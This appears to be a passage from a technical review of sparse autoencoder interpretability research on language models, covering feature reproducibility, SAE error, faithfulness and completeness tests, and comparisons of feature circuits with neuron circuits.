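Estimates of how many features recur vary widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. They found that 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses the same threshold but also requires the two features to be each other's closest match,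 and reports rates of 1.1% to 3.9%.

The amount of training data may explain some of this gap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million, so two SAEs can preserve a model's behaviour about equally well with mostly different features. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable in the main setup of Gerasimov and colleagues.

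Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features, which recur across SAEs, damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. The most influential nodes in a circuit may therefore be the most reproducible. The unstable features also tended to lie in a subspace that was similar across SAEs, though their individual directions were not, so two circuits could use the same information in the model but divide it among different features.

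A similar direction still does not guarantee a similar effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, recorded the change δ in the model's output, and then separately removed its closest counterpart from another SAE and recorded the change δ′. The removal carries over if

Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

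where the sums run over the test images. A counterpart that causes the same change at half the strength just passes.

In three setups with 2,560 pairs each, the removal carried over for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs. No pairs passed when Li used SAEs with random directions or shuffled the pairs among trained features, so the successes are not accidental. But in the setup with the lowest rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the two features had similar directions and responded to similar directions in the input. Such features can still be active in different places or to different degrees. Suppose two features have the same overall strength and a direction similarity of 0.95, but their activations across image patches have a similarity of 0.9. The error at the layer where Li removes them is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.29, already above the limit.

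Li tested whether a weighted sum of all features in the second SAE could replace a single feature that has no good match there. The number of passing pairs rose only slightly, for example from 1,790 to 1,852 in the setup with the highest rate. This makes it less likely that most failures come from one SAE splitting a feature that the other keeps whole. Whole circuits could still carry over better than their individual features, since Li tested only single features, and only in vision models.

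A set of features that passes both tests is sufficient and necessary within one dictionary, for the prompts and replacement values used, but other sets may also pass. A researcher can test how much an explanation depends on the dictionary by training a second SAE from another seed, choosing a new circuit from its features, and checking whether ablating each circuit changes the model's answers to the same prompts in the same way.

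## SAE error and whether the features alone suffice

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, so a circuit of features always leaves a remainder, called SAE error, that no feature describes. Researchers can keep this error at its normal value in every run, treat error nodes like features and select those with large attribution scores, or delete all errors by fixing them at a constant. Li and Subramani keep the errors. Marks and colleagues select among them in their main experiments and delete them in two variants.

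### What a score means with and without the errors

Keeping the SAE errors usually makes a faithfulness test easier to pass. A high score then supports the claim that the chosen features and the unexplained errors are together enough for the task. Only a high score with the errors deleted shows that the features are enough on their own.

By contrast, when the errors are kept, a low completeness score is stronger evidence that the circuit's features are necessary. If the researcher ablates those features and leaves all errors in the complement, the later layers can still use any task information that the SAE failed to capture. A score near 0 then shows that neither the other features nor the errors could preserve performance on the task. If the researcher ablates the errors too, their loss may have caused the low score.

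For example, suppose a model's average logit difference is 4.0 and falls to 0.5 when every node is ablated, and we are testing a set of 50 features in it. The table gives invented but plausible results for different combinations of features and errors.

| Nodes kept | Logit difference | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| All features and all errors | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 50 features and all errors | 3.3 | 0.80 |
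| All features, no errors | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| 50 features, no errors | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| All errors, no features | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.00 |

With the errors kept, the 50 features appear to explain 80% of the model's performance. But half of this depends on the errors, which score 0.20 by themselves and add another 0.20 only when the features are also present. A researcher who keeps the errors in every run should also keep them in the empty circuit. The score is then (3.3 − 1.2) / (4.0 − 1.2) = 0.75, which measures what the features add to the errors.

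The third row is worth computing before searching for a circuit. If all the features together reach only 0.71 without the errors, a small subset is unlikely to do better, unless it leaves out features that push towards the wrong answer.

The errors also affect the sum of the two scores. In an additive model, faithfulness and completeness add up to 1 only if each node is in exactly one of the circuit and the complement. Suppose the errors contribute a share e of the model's improvement over the empty circuit. If the researcher leaves them in place in both runs, the sum is 1 + e, and if the researcher deletes them from both, the sum is 1 − e. With e = 0.2, the first sum is 1.2, which would look like redundancy, and the second is 0.8, which would look like dependence, even though no nodes interact.

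### Deleting the errors in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues scored their subject-verb agreement circuits with the selected error nodes, without any error nodes, and with only the attention and MLP error nodes removed. Deleting the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. Deleting only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The high faithfulness of their small circuits is therefore evidence about the features and errors together. Their completeness result is more informative about the features because they obtained it with every error still in place.

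The damage can be large even though the errors held only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, because variance counts all directions equally, while a later layer may use only a few. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was (3.1, 1.9) and the reconstruction was (3, 2). The error, (0.1, −0.1), has only 0.15% of the activation's squared length. But if a later layer uses the difference between the two coordinates, it receives 1.0 instead of 1.2, a loss of one sixth.

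The model is also more sensitive to losing the SAE error from the residual stream than from a single attention or MLP output. Deleting this error in one layer changes the input to all later layers, and Marks and colleagues deleted it in many layers at once.

Two studies from 2024 had already suggested that SAE error is more than random noise. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, so the size of an error understates its effect. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the error, so the error has structure that a better dictionary might partly capture.

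Error nodes also make circuits look smaller than they are. In Pythia-70M, each one counts as a single node but holds 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison with neurons unfair. For a case study of agreement across a relative clause, they chose a circuit small enough to annotate by hand. It had 86 nodes, some of them errors, and a faithfulness of only 0.21. They noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and suggest that this share could measure SAE quality.

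### Testing all the features at once

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test the whole dictionary before asking about any subset. Let a be an activation and â its reconstruction, so that the error is a − â. To test sufficiency, they replace a with â and compute

sufficiency = average logit difference with â / average logit difference of the intact model

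This deletes the error and keeps every feature. The score is a plain ratio, not a normalized one.

The necessity test removes the features and keeps the error. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) replace a with

E[â] + (a − â)

where E[â] is the average reconstruction over the task's prompts. This is the same as mean-ablating every feature and leaving the error alone. Because averaging is linear, E[â] = Σᵢ f̄ᵢ vᵢ + b. Adding the error gives

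E[â] + (a − â) = Σᵢ f̄ᵢ vᵢ + b + ε(x)

so every feature is at its mean and the error has its normal value for the prompt.

The 2025 version uses E[a] + (a − â) instead. Since E[a] is E[â] plus the average error, the two replacements differ by that average, which is the same for every prompt. Training tends to push the average error towards zero on the training data, because the SAE's bias b can absorb a constant offset. The difference should therefore be small for an SAE trained on the task's prompts, but it could matter for one trained on other text.

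The necessity score compares the result with mean-ablating the whole activation:

necessity = 1 − |m(error only) − m(mean)| / |m(M) − m(mean)|

Here m(error only) is the average logit difference after the replacement, and m(mean) is the average after mean ablation of the same locations. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, and m(M) is 3.3, the score is 1 − 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.8. The ideal score of 1 means that the error helps the model no more than a constant would.

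Apart from the constant in the 2025 version, the fraction is the absolute value of a completeness score for a circuit that contains every feature at the tested locations. A necessity of 0.8 corresponds to a completeness score of 0.2 or −0.2, so an error that helps gets the same necessity score as one that harms by the same amount. Unlike in Marks and colleagues' score, the rest of the model stays intact, so the baseline is the model with only the tested locations ablated.

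An SAE can fail both tests even if it has found the right features. The sparsity penalty grows with the size of feature activations, so training can leave them somewhat too small. Suppose a model activation has a plural signal of 6 but the SAE assigns the plural feature only 4.5. The remaining 1.5 is in the error and points in the same direction. If the logit difference is proportional to this signal and zero after mean ablation, both sufficiency and necessity are 0.75, even though the dictionary contains the plural feature.

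### The results on indirect object identification

Makelov and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2 small with IOI sentences, on which the right name led by an average of 3.3. They used the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit and intervened on the outputs of groups of heads with the same role, such as all the name movers and their backups, which has a stronger effect than changing a single head.

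At each location, they compared three dictionaries:

- A supervised dictionary, which they computed from three known properties of each sentence: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first.
- A task SAE, trained on 20,000 IOI sentences. It has 1,024 features, and usually fewer than 25 are active at a time.
- A web-text SAE, trained on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. It has 8,192 features, usually with 2 to 12 active.

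The supervised features need no training. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences in which this is true, minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction adds three such features, one for each property, to the overall average. This dictionary shows what a sparse description can achieve at a given location. If it passes the tests there and an SAE fails them, the SAE failed even though an adequate sparse description exists.

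The supervised dictionaries and task SAEs did well on both tests, but the web-text SAEs did not. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the IOI sentences match the task better than general text does. In their 2024 version, they called the task SAEs' approximation significantly worse than the supervised one, though not catastrophically bad, but in the 2025 version they call the same kind of SAE good at sufficiency and necessity. The task SAEs also had an advantage because the researchers selected them partly by how much of the logit difference their reconstructions recovered, which is nearly what the sufficiency test measures.

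The weak result for web-text SAEs is more relevant to feature circuits, because researchers usually take features from SAEs trained on general text. If all of an SAE's features together cannot support a task, a circuit of 50 of them is unlikely to explain it without the SAE's error. However, these SAEs were small and early, and 20% to 90% of their features were never or almost never active. Larger SAEs may do better, so it is best to repeat the test for each new SAE and task.

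When the researchers instead described each sentence by its first, second and third names, the resulting dictionaries approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Recording which names occur was not enough without separately describing their roles. Because a plausible description can fail, the success of the original three properties is more meaningful.

### Interpretable features only

A dictionary can pass both tests even if nobody understands its features. Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with features that match a simple description, such as "the indirect object is Mary" or "the subject is one of these ten names". They measured the match by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's active prompts that fit the description) and recall (the share of fitting prompts on which the feature is active):

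F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a feature is active on 50 prompts, 40 of which have Mary as the indirect object, its precision is 0.8. If 80 prompts in total have Mary as the indirect object, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.62.

The researchers tested sufficiency by subtracting every active feature with an F1 score below a threshold, and necessity by subtracting the other active features. With a threshold of 0.6, keeping the interpretable features of task SAEs often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. But subtracting features from an activation leaves the SAE error in place, so the sufficiency result shows only that the interpretable features are enough together with the error. The necessity result is stronger because neither the error nor the less interpretable features could make up for the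 removed features.

Makelov and colleagues also ran a version without the SAE error, using the outputs of the name movers. They took some feature activations from the original prompt and others from a prompt with a different answer, and passed only the resulting reconstruction to the later layers. To test sufficiency, they took the interpretable features from the other prompt and checked whether the model switched to that prompt's answer. To test necessity, they kept the interpretable features at their original values, replaced all the others, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. With a threshold of 0.6, the features did well on both tests.

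At thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, the interpretable features were much less able to switch the answer. Yet keeping only the features with an F1 score above 0.8, and changing all the others, still preserved the original answer. The researchers find this remarkable, but preserving an answer probably requires less from the features than switching it, because the rest of the model continues to process the original prompt in both tests. That works against the interpretable features when they carry the new name and supports them when they carry the old one.

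### A control with random directions

Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. An attention head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so a dictionary of 1,024 random directions can reconstruct it if enough of them are active at once. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with the feature directions frozen at their random starting values, so that only the other parameters were learned.

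They used this control in a third kind of test, which edits the model's representation of a sentence. For example, to change the indirect object from Mary to another name, they removed a few features from the activation and added a few from a sentence with the new name. They then checked whether the model made the same prediction as when it was given the full activation from that sentence. SAEs with frozen directions did significantly worse than ordinary task SAEs, which is evidence that training finds useful directions. But this comparison does not show how much better the learned features do than random directions on the tests of sufficiency and necessity.

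In the 2024 version, the frozen SAEs did about as well at editing as the web-text SAEs. Edits with the web-text SAEs often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes changing 32 was not enough. In the 2025 version, ordinary task SAEs were markedly worse than the supervised dictionaries when only two features could change, but two newer types trained on the task, gated and top-k SAEs, were competitive with the dictionaries. A task's features can therefore support its behaviour as a whole while being too entangled to change one property at a time.

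### A bound on what the reconstruction loses

Tests on a sample of prompts don't establish how well the reconstruction will do on new text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, address this with a statistical guarantee. They replace the activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure the loss, the average surprise per token in bits. To keep the loss bounded, they average the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

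They also restrict the SAE to a pool G of features that were active on a separate sample of text. The bound for the original model M is

R(M) ≤ R(G) + g + Δη

where the terms are:

- R(M), the expected loss of the original model on new text
- R(G), the expected loss of the model with reconstructions from the pool
- g, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions
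- η, the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool
- Δ, the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate these terms from a sample and add a margin for sampling error. They consider the result informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The table shows their results at five of the model's layers, without the sampling margin. The last column shows how often the original model and the one with unrestricted reconstructions rank the same token first.

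| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | Gap g | η | Bound | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.0090 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.0518 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.0201 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 0.0122 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.0029 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layer 30, for instance, the three terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049, which add up to 7.17. With 10,000 test sequences, the sampling margin raises this to 7.92. The original model has a loss of 5.29, so the bound is loose even at the best layer. One reason is that the loss with the reconstruction already includes most of the increase caused by reconstruction error, and the gap then adds it again. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the original model directly gives a much tighter bound, but that bound would not involve the SAE.

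The threshold for an informative bound is low enough that layer 20 meets it with enough test data, even though the reconstruction changes the most likely token nearly two thirds of the time. Such a certificate is therefore a minimum requirement, and the gap g is more informative about whether the features suffice. In the comparison across models, restricting the model to pool reconstructions raised the loss by about 0.2 bits in GPT-2 small, 0.5 in Gemma-2B and 0.9 in Llama-3-8B, each at one chosen layer.

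Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also examined why early layers do so badly in Llama-3-8B. They compared the original and reconstructed activations immediately after the replacement and again after further layers. Early reconstructions were worse than late ones to begin with, and the next few layers greatly amplified their difference from the original activations. For late reconstructions, the difference grew little. This supports the idea that deleting a small error can do great damage if many layers follow. But the pattern did not hold in GPT-2 small, where the bound hardly depended on the layer. The evaluation also kept only the 64 most active features per token, which may account for some of the loss, since the developers had not necessarily trained each SAE that way.

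The term for missing features, η, matters for circuits because a researcher who chooses features on one set of prompts may omit some that new prompts require. For Llama-3-8B, η fell from 0.25 to 0.003 as the sample used to build the pool grew from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens, while the gap hardly changed. More data can therefore add missing features to the pool, but it cannot improve the SAE's reconstruction. The final pool contained 99.7% of the dictionary, so the bound applies to nearly the whole SAE, not to a small circuit.

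In another experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal randomly reassigned the activations to other features, keeping the number of active features and their strengths the same. The gap increased substantially in all three models. This shows that the reconstruction depends on which features are active, but they note that the same would be true of a dictionary nobody can interpret.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use "faithfulness" only for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions on general text. They do not keep the error and ablate the features, so their framework has no counterpart to completeness. An SAE with a small gap on general text could lose the information needed for a rare task, because such a task hardly affects the average loss. To support a claim about subject-verb agreement, a researcher would still need to delete the errors on agreement prompts and measure the logit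 difference.

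## Features compared with neurons on subject-verb agreement

Researchers have used subject-verb agreement to compare how many SAE features and how many neurons a circuit needs to score well. In a 2024 experiment, circuits needed far fewer features than neurons. Two years later, a different choice of neurons and a better way of ranking them removed most of the difference.

### The experiment on Pythia-70M

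For each of the four agreement forms, Marks and colleagues built some circuits from SAE features and error nodes, and others from neurons, meaning the coordinates of the same attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual-stream vectors. They estimated each node's indirect effect with integrated gradients, varied the selection threshold to get circuits of many sizes, and plotted faithfulness and completeness against the number of nodes.

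They computed the scores on held-out prompts and ablated nodes only from layer 2 onwards, because nodes in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words. Leaving out the early layers makes the test easier for both kinds of circuit. The model may already have computed whether the subject is singular or plural by layer 2, in which case the score measures only how later layers carry and use that information.

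On average over the four forms, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The completeness scores also favored features. Eliminating the model's preference for the right verb required ablating only a few feature nodes but hundreds of neurons.

Counting nodes favours features over neurons in two ways. First, an error node counts as one node although it holds a whole vector. Second, each SAE has 32,768 features, whereas the activation has only 512 coordinates, so the features are more likely to include a direction close to one that is useful for the task. In the extreme case, a circuit might need only one node if the dictionary had a feature for "the next verb is plural", and the circuit's size would then reflect the dictionary more than the model.

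### The circuit they could read

For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes by hand and found two pathways. In the first, features in the embedding and the MLPs detect the number of the main subject and promote verbs that match it. The second starts the same way, but features that detect the boundaries of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number information to the last token. The circuit shares more than 85% of its features with the one for prepositional phrases and fewer with the circuits for the other two forms. This fits Finlayson and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-2 has a separate mechanism for adjacent subjects and verbs.

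However, this circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. If the full model had an average logit difference of 4.0 and the empty circuit 0.5, as in the running example, the 86 nodes would reach about 1.24. The circuit would still favor the correct verb on average, but it would lose nearly four fifths of the full model's improvement over the empty circuit. The two pathways therefore describe the nodes with the largest individual effects, but most of the performance depends on nodes below the threshold, whether they act alone or together with the 86.

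The low score also seems inconsistent with the main result, in which fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance. This may be because the main result is an average over four forms, while the 86 nodes belong to one of the two forms with an attractor. Faithfulness might also rise steeply just below the chosen threshold. In either case, the researchers annotated a different circuit from the one that reproduces the behaviour, so a high score for the circuit that reproduces it does not support their account of the annotated one.

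### Neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They kept the same four forms and split of prompts, and again included an SAE error in the circuit if its attribution score exceeded the threshold. Their features came from a version of Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, with eight features per activation coordinate.

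Their first change was to measure MLP neurons at a different point. An MLP in this model expands its 4,096-coordinate input to 14,336 hidden activations, applying a nonlinear function along the way. A matrix called the down-projection then combines these into an output with 4,096 coordinates. Marks and colleagues had used the output coordinates as their neurons, but Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations.

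For example, suppose a hidden neuron has an activation of 2, and the down-projection multiplies it by the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The neuron then adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the output. A circuit of hidden neurons can keep this contribution with one node, but a circuit of output coordinates needs four, and these also include whatever other neurons add to those coordinates. In the real model, a single neuron can write to thousands of coordinates.

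Circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages the model to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons. No comparable function acts separately on each output coordinate. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Hidden neurons' scores had a wider spread and more outliers, so the top few nodes accounted for more of the total effect. The top-ranked hidden neurons were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the top-ranked output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

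### A better attribution method

With integrated gradients, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The second change was to rank nodes by relevance patching (RelP), which estimates a node's effect in a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on the current prompt, but treats certain quantities as constants when computing slopes:

- the attention weights, which determine how much each token position contributes
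- the divisor that normalizes the size of the residual stream
- the factor σ(x) in the MLP's nonlinear function, SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases

SiLU reaches its minimum at an input of about −1.28, where its output is about −0.28 and its slope is zero. A method that multiplies the input by this slope would attribute none of the output to the input. If σ(−1.28) ≈ 0.22 is held constant, the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives −0.28, the actual output.

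Llama's MLPs also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, which would cause double counting. If the quantities are 2x and 3x, their product is 6x², with slope 12x. At x = 1, the product is 6, but the slope times the input is 12. RelP therefore halves the slope wherever two such quantities are multiplied, so that the attributions in each layer add up to the same total. When there is a partner prompt, Arora and colleagues multiply the slope by the difference between the node's activations on the two prompts instead of by the activation itself.

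RelP affects only the choice of nodes, because the scores are computed on the original model. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons achieved near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap to SAE features on MLP outputs. RelP also improved the faithfulness of circuits built from MLP-output and residual-stream coordinates. It helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream.

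| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| SAE features per coordinate | 64 | 8 |
| MLP neurons | Output coordinates | Output coordinates and hidden activations |
| Attribution method | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and RelP |
| Circuit size for neurons | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 200 for near-perfect scores |
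| Circuit size for features | Fewer than 100 for most of the performance | Similar to hidden neurons |

Arora and colleagues tested one kind of node at a time, so the attention heads keep operating in a circuit of MLP neurons. Their result therefore shows only that 200 neurons can replace all the MLP neurons, of which there are 458,752 per token position, when the rest of the model is intact. The rest of the model is also intact in the tests of SAEs on MLP outputs, so the comparison between neurons and SAEs is fair, but it covers less of the model than the comparison in Pythia-70M.

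The nodes are also easier to narrow down than the connections between them. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. That is too many to read in a diagram, though a list of 200 neurons may be short enough.

### Other models, data and replacement values

The results were similar in two Gemma models. In Gemma-2-2B, hidden neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those from MLP outputs, and close in size to those from SAE features. Increasing the SAE's width from about 16,000 features to 65,000 barely changed the size of feature circuits, which suggests that a larger dictionary doesn't automatically give smaller circuits, at least in this range. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern between neurons, MLP outputs and SAE features, using SAEs of the smaller width.

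Partner prompts are hard to construct for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison without using them to choose the nodes. Circuits of hidden neurons were still considerably smaller than circuits of the other kinds of node, and RelP was still better than integrated gradients. Both findings also held when the researchers scored the circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, so the advantage of hidden neurons does not depend on one replacement value.

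RelP's advantage is less clear for larger units. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. RelP's average circuit-model distance for Llama 3.1 on this benchmark was 0.08 (lower is better), the same as simple attribution patching, while two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. Better ranking seems to matter more when a researcher chooses among hundreds of thousands of neurons than among about a thousand heads and blocks.

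### What the size of a circuit measures

If Arora and colleagues had used only MLP outputs and integrated gradients, they would have confirmed that features need far fewer nodes than neurons. They would have reached this different conclusion with the same model, task and SAEs. The curve of scores against circuit size depends on both the dictionary and the attribution method, and whether the result looks impressive depends on the baseline.

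Suppose 100 features have a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness score of 0.1. They carry enough information for the task, and the model does badly without them. But if 200 neurons score equally well, the scores are no evidence that the model computes with the features rather than the neurons. The two sets could also be different descriptions of the same underlying directions. The Llama and Gemma results do not show how well hidden neurons would have scored in Pythia-70M, but they do mean that the general argument that neurons are too numerous to form small circuits no longer holds.

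Arora and colleagues recommend hidden MLP neurons as a baseline for new dictionary methods. Neurons need no extra training, and because they leave no reconstruction error, a circuit with enough of them can match the model.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another baseline is an SAE whose training is restricted so that it learns less than an ordinary one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same activations. In the first version, the feature directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, they can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, so training cannot change which patterns in the activation each feature responds to.

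The table gives results for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features, with an average of 160 active per token. Probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that sees only one feature, where guessing would give 0.5. Editing measures whether transplanting feature values can change one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, without changing others, such as the language spoken in Paris.

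| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match trained ones and that these measures cannot confirm that features are meaningful. But "match" is too strong for most of their own statistical results. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30, though the differences in probing were often small.

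The version that comes closest to a trained SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as

v = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random r is almost at right angles to any given target, so v can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a direction that training finds useful. This leaves a lot of room for learning. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the possible similarity falls to about 0.31. Editing then dropped only from 0.728 to 0.681, though, so the extra freedom does not explain most of the result.

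In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong directions, even when correct ones exist.

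Korznikov and colleagues did not measure faithfulness or completeness, so their results do not show how a circuit of random features would score on agreement. The results do give a reason to test this, because a search through tens of thousands of directions will find some that happen to correlate with grammatical number, and these correlations can hold on new prompts. Held-out prompts therefore protect against overfitting to particular nouns, but they do not show that a useful direction is a unit of the model's computation.

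The researcher would have to treat SAE errors carefully in such a test. A poor dictionary leaves more of the activation in the error, but each error still counts as one node. With no features, the error would be the entire activation, and a few error nodes could be perfectly faithful. Completeness with every error kept is a harder test for a random dictionary, because if number information is spread over many features and the error, ablating a few features should leave most of it in place. The completeness score in Pythia-70M would therefore be more useful to compare with a random dictionary's score.

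### Choosing features by regression

A method from June 2026 selects features without any interventions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* introduces CircuitLasso, which predicts the features of a later layer from those of an earlier one. If Z₁ holds the earlier activations and Z₂ the later ones over many sentences, the method looks for the matrix A that minimizes

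‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The remaining coefficients are the circuit's connections. CircuitLasso needs only forward passes to collect activations. On a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, which uses larger components than SAE features, it took 16.3 seconds per case on average and made 3.16 errors. A method based on integrated gradients took 49.1 seconds and made 2.98 errors.

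The paper then applies faithfulness and completeness to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-2 small does not output such judgments, so the method also fits a linear classifier to the features of the last layer. The metric is the probability of "acceptable" minus the probability of "unacceptable". Under node ablation, the circuits scored about as well as those from the intervention-based method of Marks and colleagues, which was run without SAE errors or the SAEs for attention and MLP outputs.

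On this task, two very different ways of choosing features produced similar scores, whereas the choice between integrated gradients and RelP clearly affected the scores for neurons in Llama. The CoLA evidence is weaker because the scores come from the 8,551 sentences used to fit the circuit. With the chosen penalty, the classifier was right on 95.70% of these sentences but only 72.77% of the test sentences. When a stronger penalty shrank the coefficients almost to zero, test accuracy was still 69.14%. A circuit can therefore be faithful to the classifier on the training sentences but show little about how GPT-2 small represents grammar.

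The regression can also connect features that merely occur together. In one circuit, a feature for hunger and thirst connects to a feature for words ending in "-self". *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* attributes this connection to the two often appearing in the same sentence. The paper also removes individual connections by setting coefficients in A to zero, and finds that a few of them control the prediction, but this tests the regression and not the language model.

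### The case for features

Supporters of SAEs can reply that size isn't all that matters, because a circuit is more useful if people can tell what its nodes do. In Pythia-70M, interpretability was the clearest advantage of features over neurons. Marks and colleagues showed raters the tokens and passages on which a node was most active, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the node was ablated. The raters described each node and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

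| Nodes | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for classifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher in every group, and those with large effects on a task scored higher than random ones. The raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and the study's researchers acknowledge that this influenced the results. Raters also tended to look for topics, such as politics, and overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns, which may have lowered the scores of agreement features in particular.

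The last row comes from a practical test. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, many of which responded to gender. On biographies with balanced genders, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after they retrained the classifier. They could not do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to select 55 neurons for removal, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

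This is good evidence that the features were useful, whether or not they are the model's own units. The advantage over other methods may be smaller in larger models. When *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* repeated the task on Gemma-2-9B, the approach of Marks and colleagues reached 77.1% before retraining and 96.0% after. A method that classifies biographies by their similarity to a set of concepts reached 94.7%. In the original experiment, those concepts were 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure".

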